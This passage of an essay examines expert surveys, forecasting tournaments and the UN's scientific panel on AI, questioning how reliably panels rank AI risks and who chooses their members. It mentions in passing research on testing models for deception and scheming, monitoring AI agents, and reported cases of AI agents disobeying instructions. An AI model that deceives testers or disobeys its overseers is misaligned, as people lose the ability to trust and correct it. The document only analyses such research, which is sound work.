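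The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the study's own team, says that experts "point to three implications", including rules with enforcement and international coordination. Some panellists' comments do support enforceable rules. But the survey never asked the panel to compare rules with any alternative, so these recommendations are mainly the researchers' reasoning about the results.

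### A ranking that depends on three people

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a question closer to what a funder needs to know. They listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and asked experts to rate each one on two five-point scales:

- Importance is how far the expert agrees that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in losses.
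- Tractability is how far the expert agrees that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two averages to get a score they called "promise", with a maximum of 25. This was a single survey, so the experts never saw one another's answers. The top five were:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
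| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

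The researchers invited 515 people, and 53 took part. Each area received about five ratings on average. The area in first place had only three ratings for importance, all of them 5. If one of those three people had chosen 4, the area's average importance would have been 4.67 and its score 19.83 (4.67 × 4.25), putting it in third place. If that person had chosen 3, the area would have come sixth.

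Sixteen people rated work on finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, which ranked sixth with a score of 18.59. If one of them had rated its importance a point lower, its score would have dropped by only 0.27 and it would have fallen one place. A funder could reasonably trust that result more than the top-ranked area's, which came from fewer raters. Another 29 areas received too few ratings to be scored, so they are missing from the ranking regardless of their merits.

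Multiplying the scores also favours areas that do fairly well on both scales. An area with 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15, while one with 4 for each scores 16, although both pairs add up to 8. Controlling access to a model and its internal data scored 4.75 for importance, higher than three of the top five, but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise score was about 13. Tractability here means how much progress $10 million could buy. A government with $1 billion could get much further on security engineering and would need a different ranking. Because of this, O'Brien and colleagues published a separate list of areas that are important but hard to advance on a small budget.

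Their main list was supposed to contain only areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of its 15 entries have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50.

Another weakness is that many respondents were probably rating their own field, although nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. The researchers largely invited people who had written leading papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. Few scientists will say that their own subject is unimportant or that $10 million would achieve nothing. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues read this as widespread optimism about research that funders could support now, but it could equally reflect researchers' hopes for their own work.

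The broad pattern in the ranking is more reliable than the exact order. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities, and different people rated different areas, so this result doesn't depend on any one rater. The areas where experts agreed most also concerned testing, monitoring or detection. A funder would have decent grounds for supporting that kind of work, but not for choosing the first-ranked area over the fifth.

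### A European panel with other worries

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, which is designed to bring out experts' disagreements and the range of possible policies rather than to move experts toward agreement, as an ordinary Delphi study is. The researchers invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds between April and June 2024. Most worked in universities, think tanks or EU institutions. The researchers asked new questions and admitted new people in the second round, so they did not test whether anyone had changed their mind.

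This panel put the concentration of power in AI companies first among risks to democratic societies. Several members said that they worried more about harm in the near and medium term than about long-term threats to human existence. But the position of concentrated power changed with the question:

| Question | Position of concentrated power |
|---|---|
| Choose up to three of eight risks to democratic societies | 1st, chosen by 55% |
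| Choose the three biggest of ten gaps in the EU's approach | 1st, chosen by 55% |
| Rank seven emerging issues | 2nd |
| Rank five priorities for governing AI | 4th |

The same people answered all four questions in the same round. The wording of the last question probably explains part of the difference. It asked about addressing concentrated power "through antitrust and open-source policies", so an expert who feared the large companies but doubted those remedies had a reason to rank it lower.

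The differences on that question were also very small. The researchers added up the positions that 21 people gave to each priority, so a lower total meant a higher priority. Transparent, fair and trustworthy AI came first with 59, and concentrated power had 64. If one person had moved concentrated power from last place to first, its total would have fallen by four, each of the others would have risen by one, and it would have tied for first at 60.

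The ranking of citizen participation changed even more. When asked for the three biggest gaps, 45% of the panel included the lack of ways for citizens to take part, which tied it for second place. But participation came last when the experts had to rank five priorities, so supporters and opponents of citizens' assemblies could both cite the study accurately.

Ojanen and colleagues also used a looser standard for agreement, reporting "high" consensus when at least 80% of answers fell on two neighbouring points of the scale. The panel met this standard on whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons within a few years, because 41% thought this unlikely and 41% were neutral. The same answers would not count as agreement under the rule in the 272-expert study, because only 41% were on the median.

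### How far the question decides the answer

The 272-expert study shows most clearly how wording affects rankings. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

Only experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance rated its severity, whereas everyone could name it as a concern. The others may have been reacting to news stories about chatbots. The severity scale is another reason for the difference, because none of its ten kinds of harm is loneliness, emotional dependence or a loss of confidence in one's own judgement. A chatbot that left millions of people dependent on it, but killed few and cost them little money, would get a low score however bad the experts thought it was. A standards body that worked down the severity list would reach overreliance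 near the end, but it would take it up fairly early if it used the list of concerns.

The scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves either, although "AI welfare" was one of the 24 risks. Several experts said they did not know how to answer. The researchers left the AI welfare result out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low rating to mean that the subject was unimportant. They could do this because the mismatch between the scale and the risk was obvious. The mismatch is only partial for overreliance, so a reader could more easily miss it.

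The meaning of "harm" is also ambiguous, which affects every severity score. One panellist asked whether it meant all the damage an AI system does or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it. The panellist's example was a statistical formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so fewer of them get transplants. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, removing the formula might not help them. When Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the study in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the reader Vasco Grilo asked in a comment how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If they barely changed, the experts might be blaming AI for disasters they expected anyway. The study cannot rule this out, because the researchers did not ask the experts for a comparison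 with a world without AI.

The list of options matters as much as the wording. O'Brien and colleagues limited their survey to technical research, so liability law and competition policy could not rank first, however useful they might be. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list of 105. In the 272-expert study, an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon fits under two headings, both of which reached the top five. If the catalogue had merged those headings, another risk would have entered the top five. Cyberattacks and weapons might each have ranked lower if they had been listed separately.

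A long list also spreads the votes. If each expert chose three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would choose any given risk. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common concern, was chosen by 26.8% of the experts. That is about twice the random rate, but nearly three-quarters left it out of their top three.

The choice of panel has its clearest effect on questions about who should be in charge. In the European study, 80% of respondents opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, and one participant in that round came from industry. The panel also ranked the risk that regulation might stifle innovation last of seven issues. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's make-up may have increased its faith in formal regulation. A panel of company engineers would probably have favoured self-regulation more, and readers would have had just as much reason to discount its views.

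In the 272-expert study, three risks stay in the top five whether you sort by mean severity, by chance of catastrophe with or without mitigations, or by the experts' personal concerns: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. The other two surveys lend some support. The European panel often put concentrated power at or near the top, and O'Brien's respondents rated tests for weapons and hacking ability highly. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent groups, because people who work on AI risk read the same papers and sometimes sit on the same panels. A regulator could still sensibly start with those three risks, but these figures don't justify giving one of them twice the budget of another.

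## How accurate experts have been about AI

Several panels can rank the same risk highest and all be wrong about it. To set priorities well, a panel has to predict what AI will be able to do, estimate how likely rare disasters are, and judge which safety work will succeed. Experts now have a track record of predicting AI's abilities, but they have almost none of estimating the likelihood of disasters, and only a few recent experiments test how well they choose safety work. People who favor letting experts set the agenda assume that specialists can assess the risks, but an expert may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

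### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together two groups that could each claim, for different reasons, to know something about humanity's future, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Domain experts had studied threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Most of the superforecasters had no such background, but they had done unusually well on earlier short-range questions, mainly about geopolitics. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that "superforecaster" originally meant someone in the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

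The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They couldn't pay anyone for being right about the year 2100, so on distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

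The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups' estimates together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't converge.

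*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

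### Predicting what AI can do

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

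| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters, but this only weakly supports the claim that specialists know more, because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. The experts may also have benefited from a general optimism about technology. On green technology, where progress was slower than expected, they did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected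 $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI this happened to be right.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. This is a good reason to ask a panel instead of a single adviser, although even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend.

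More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public. Todd had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters expected a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

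AI researchers have made large errors in predicting AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

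Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but by Todd's reckoning they came closer than the other groups. This complicates choosing a panel without conflicts of interest, because the people with the largest stake in AI had the better record. They could see unreleased models, and they had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress. Because progress was rapid, either could explain their accuracy.

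Some forecasts were much better. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, which is especially important to a safety panel. The median forecast was 62%, and AI scored 82%. Specialists have also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, their own scenario of very fast progress, and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

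Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now. Even with a perfect forecast of benchmark scores, a panel would not have known how much had changed outside the laboratory.

Panels also compete with AI systems at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems matched superforecasters on its test in July 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison used old human forecasts and left out the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He was less sure about conditional questions, which ask how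 one event would affect the chance of another.

Setting priorities depends heavily on conditional questions. A legislator wants to know how far a risk would fall if a law required companies to adopt a certain safeguard, and how far it would fall without the law. Only one of these futures will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

### Why the record does not carry over to disasters

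Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions. Collective forecasts in the analysis generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

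Experts can't check their forecasts of AI catastrophe against a base rate, meaning how often such events have happened before. An insurer can use past house fires to estimate next year's, but no AI system has ever killed a tenth of humanity. The absence of past cases is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

Waiting would settle surprisingly little. Suppose an official starts out thinking that the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% are equally likely to be the right probability. If the century ends without a catastrophe, the official should then give the superforecasters' figure a probability of

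0.9787 / (0.9787 + 0.88) ≈ 53%

Almost eight decades of evidence would have moved the official from 50% to 53%. A catastrophe would move the official to about 85% in favour of the experts, but by then the answer would be of little use.

Predicting what AI will be able to do is only part of estimating the chance of a disaster. Suppose two people both think it 90% likely that AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe. The first gives a 50% chance that someone then misuses it or that it acts destructively by itself, and a 40% chance that defences then fail, so her estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. The second puts those chances at 5% and 3%, which gives 0.135%. Both would score the same for predicting capabilities, but the first thinks disaster is more than 100 times as likely.

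In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that most of the 46 biosecurity experts in a study had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030. AI had already crossed it in early 2025. The experts and a group of top forecasters also thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. The timing error is a reason to distrust the experts' sense of how fast AI is moving, but it isn't evidence that the risk estimate is too high or too low.

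The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One of these, again about capabilities, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

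AI risk specialists and superforecasters each have a plausible source of bias. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers for a living. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions where dramatic change was rare, and expecting little change led them to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. The 10% to 20% figures in the 272-expert study come from specialists, so they may reflect whatever bias specialists have.

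A government may not need to decide which group is right before it acts. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so even the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate implies an expected loss of more than 17 million lives. That would justify substantial spending on prevention, if it worked. Whether the risk is 2% or 12% matters more for drastic measures, such as halting the development of a useful technology.

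### Judging which safety work will succeed

Funding panels have to compare research proposals before anyone has carried them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI safety researchers do this. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

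Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, they matched 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance only for revised preferences that researchers reported holding with strong confidence. Those matched 68% of the time but made up less than a fifth of the total.

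For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that human experts agree with the researcher's ranking 77% of the time. A stricter calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were near chance. The 77% estimate applies to pairs selected for being clear, whereas a funding panel would also have to judge unclear ones.

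The reference labels record what another researcher preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If each expert independently picks the better proposal with probability *p*, two experts agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If experts made mistakes independently, 77% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 87% of the time, and 53% agreement would mean about 62%. But safety researchers may make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are not independent, 77% agreement is compatible with average accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

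The recorded discussions help to explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. More discussion may not settle these last two kinds of disagreement. The researchers also had only 90 minutes for about 15 proposals. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A panel with a week to read and check earlier work might do better.

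An experiment from the same month did measure results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on whatever worked. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The experimenters then implemented the 30 ideas the researchers submitted.

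A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. It scored zero if it failed to improve on any one of the tests or significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, every human idea scored zero.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI agents have better ideas than experts, but better evidence that experienced people often can't tell in advance whether an idea will work. Panels have to make that judgment when they rank untested proposals.

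Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well, so an expert's choice of starting point added little. Human ideas may still have helped, because all the agents had read the existing human research. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a funder could have agents try many approaches instead of asking a panel to pick one.

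Before the agents began, people still had to decide that deception and sycophancy were worth reducing and that the tests measured them properly. A panel could reasonably concentrate on these decisions, since agents given a poor test would efficiently pursue the wrong goal.

Much safety research has no test of this kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of this research are hard to supervise, so work can look convincing while containing systematic errors that both humans and AI agents miss. A review panel would offer limited protection, because its members might miss the same errors.

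Human researchers seem to keep an advantage in open-ended work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that research communities later published. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. The rating for chance of success is itself an expert prediction. A funder could test how accurate such predictions are by supporting a few proposals that its panel rejected and comparing their results with those of the proposals the panel chose.

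## Who sits on the panels and whom they answer to

A good forecasting record would not by itself entitle a panel to set priorities for everyone else. People may accept that the members are competent and still object to how they were chosen, to who pays for their work, or to having no way to replace them. These doubts about legitimacy matter in practice because advisory panels can't compel anyone and depend on governments and companies being willing to listen.

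The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most ambitious attempt at a panel that all countries would accept. Its 40 members give every UN member state an assessment of the evidence on AI's benefits and risks, but they cannot make rules.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly, which has 193 member states, agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create the panel. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires two co-chairs, one from a developed country. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates. He proposed 40 of them, no more than two of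 any nationality.

Governments could nominate candidates, but they voted only on the complete list. Negotiators had considered giving them more say. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a draft from May 2025 in which a committee of 20 would have appointed the panel's members, and states would have nominated and elected half of that committee.

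In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reports. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* explains why two of the four dissenters objected. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian institutions, including a senior post at a leading state-owned bank.

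Better selection of members could have satisfied Ukraine but not the United States, which objected to the UN having such a panel "as currently constituted" and to the forum that receives its reports. So the country with the most advanced AI industry doesn't accept that the panel has any standing, however good its members are.

The 40 members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women, but their workplaces are less diverse than their nationalities. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities, while Nigeria's member works in Canada and Egypt's works in Switzerland. These people may know their home countries well, but they don't live with the weak infrastructure and scarce computing power that the panel is supposed to help governments address.

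Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four members have their main jobs at large US technology firms: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. At least three others help to run companies, including the Russian member, who is a managing director at Sberbank.

### The preliminary report and its reception in Geneva

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

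The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. American institutions released 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

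Much of the report is about people the technology serves badly. Current models work well in few of the world's 7,000 languages. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

The panel also says it can't yet tell whether gains on single tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes and voluntary commitments, but little evidence on which of them work. It left out military AI because the General Assembly had excluded the subject, so governments shaped the report's agenda even though they didn't edit its text.

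Ressa described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. She explained that forty people from different backgrounds had to agree, so the most contested claims needed the most evidence. This is a fair defence against the charge of alarmism, but the need for agreement also means that readers can't tell which warnings the members dropped, or how many had wanted to keep each one.

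At the same briefing, journalists asked repeatedly why the panel made no recommendations. Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. But the panel does not keep them entirely apart. In its report, it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. This is a mild endorsement, but the United States disputes whether the UN should host such talks.

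Governments received the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that the United States took part only at working level and that its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

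The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue's co-chairs emphasised capacity in their summary, and the UN Innovation Network quotes them as wanting countries to have "capacity, not access alone". A panel that answered more directly to governments would probably spend less time on loss of control and more on data centres and training.

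Tanner and colleagues write that several participants at a private policy forum later that month thought the panel had helped move the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security, while others found the meeting's talks abstract. Participants also noted that the panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, in May 2027. After that, the panel may have no dedicated forum to report to.

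### Whether governments should approve the text

The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and a larger role in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

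Both sides had a reasonable case. A formal role may be the only way for a poor country with few AI researchers to be heard, but a government that can change a text can also remove passages that embarrass it.

During the negotiations, three Oxford-affiliated scholars had proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). Under their plan, 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write the annual report, and a council of 40 elected member states would review it. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording or approving the report would require a two-thirds vote.

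| Body | Who can change the text | What one dissenting government can do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, summaries for policymakers | Governments, by consensus | Hold up a sentence |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair, after seeking agreement | Have its nominee's dissent noted |
| UN panel on AI | The panel's members | Complain publicly |
| Oxford proposal | The experts, or 27 of 40 states | Add a footnote |

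Under the Oxford rules, the United States could have recorded its disagreement in the report if it had held a seat on the council. Readers would then have known which claims it rejected. Instead, it rejects the whole exercise without having to say whether any finding is wrong.

The weakness of the proposal is the vote on the finished report. If all 40 states take part, approval needs 27 votes, so 14 states acting together can block it. They could not rewrite a paragraph themselves, but they could threaten to withhold approval until the experts rewrote it. Morse and colleagues could avoid this by keeping the footnotes and the power to amend, and having the report published on a fixed date whether or not the council approves it.

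Because the panel is independent of governments, it is also closer to the UN's own officials. Oweke says member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The head of that office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The staff who edit the panel's reports answer to the panel on substance, which gives it some protection from UN officials' influence.

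### The same people on several panels

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's Scientific Panel and is a lead author of the Singapore Consensus. When all four warn about the same risk, a minister may take the warnings as four separate confirmations.

The panels' agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Suppose a panel would call a risk urgent 80% of the time if it is urgent, and 30% of the time if it isn't. Someone who starts out undecided should be about 73% confident that the risk is urgent after one such panel says so. Three more panels independently reaching the same view should raise that confidence to 98%, but if they only repeated the first panel's reasoning, it should stay at 73%.

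Published lists of members and contributors suggest that the real panels lie somewhere in between. Of the 99 people on the UN and EU panels, only Bengio belongs to both. There is more overlap with the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, and the first edition of the Singapore Consensus:

| Group | Size | Also contributed to the 2025 Safety Report | Also contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus |
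|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | 40 | 5 | At least 1 |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 | 3 | At least 4 |
| Drafting committee of the Singapore Consensus | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Bengio is included in every figure. The others from the UN panel are Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Most members of the large panels do not appear on another panel, but the overlap is greater among the people in charge. The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair of the EU panel and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and both contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to advise on the 2025 Safety Report.

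The panels also draw on one another's reports. The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report when it presents the "evidence dilemma" as the central problem for policymakers, and again when it warns that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. On these points, the UN report endorses the Safety Report's assessment but adds little new evidence.

The UN and the EU found 99 qualified people for their panels, with only one in common. This makes it less convincing to argue that the same names recur across panels because few people understand the most advanced AI systems well enough to judge them. That argument is still plausible for narrow subjects, such as whether a model can deceive its testers. It is also more convincing for leaders, because a new panel needs a chair whom governments and scientists already recognise, and the UN panel's members elected Bengio themselves.

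Endorsement by newcomers carries some weight, because a philosopher, a physician and a children's rights scholar on the UN panel could have refused to sign a text that exaggerated the danger. Their agreement would carry more weight if the panel, as a Delphi study can, had published their initial views before they read a draft or heard from the co-chairs.

### Who sets the questions

A panel with members from every continent can still take its questions from a much smaller group. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argued that a narrow research community and its funders were defining AI safety as a technical problem. They thought that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which harms count or whose values a "safe" system should follow. A model that does exactly what its owner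 wants may succeed technically and still give its owner far too much power.

The criticism is strongest when it concerns funding. AI companies employ many safety researchers, and a few wealthy donors have paid for much of the rest of the field. If a donor thinks loss of control is the greatest danger, researchers will run more experiments and publish more papers on it. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so even unbiased members will find plenty of evidence on that subject and much less on, say, how automated welfare decisions affect people in Kenya. The panel itself reports that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings.

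Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, see the same pattern in the preliminary report. They say it emphasises advanced AI and catastrophic risk, covers the harms of existing systems in less depth, and so reflects the research interests of prominent panel members. They also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own products but relies on developers' benchmark scores for its claims about progress.

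The second objection is hard to answer, and the first is partly right. The report presents its main evidence under eight headings. Two concern the measurement and control of advanced systems, and the other six cover subjects such as concentration of power, languages, the information people rely on, and human rights. Ressa has spent her career on disinformation, so the emphasis reflects the interests of both co-chairs. The panel hasn't explained how it chose its topics, so readers can't tell whether the members judged them most important or simply knew them best.

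A narrow community may still have asked the right questions. In 2023, much of the worry about AI agents disobeying instructions rested on theory, but the UN panel could later cite cases. Most of the non-governmental groups that wrote to the Geneva consultations also put safety first, though they may have meant something broader by it than researchers do. Nelson, herself a critic, was a senior adviser to the 2025 Safety Report, but the next edition still dropped bias and privacy.

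### What industry members did to a European text

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave the best-known account of industry influence on an AI panel. He was one of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Industry was heavily represented, and by his count only four members were ethicists.

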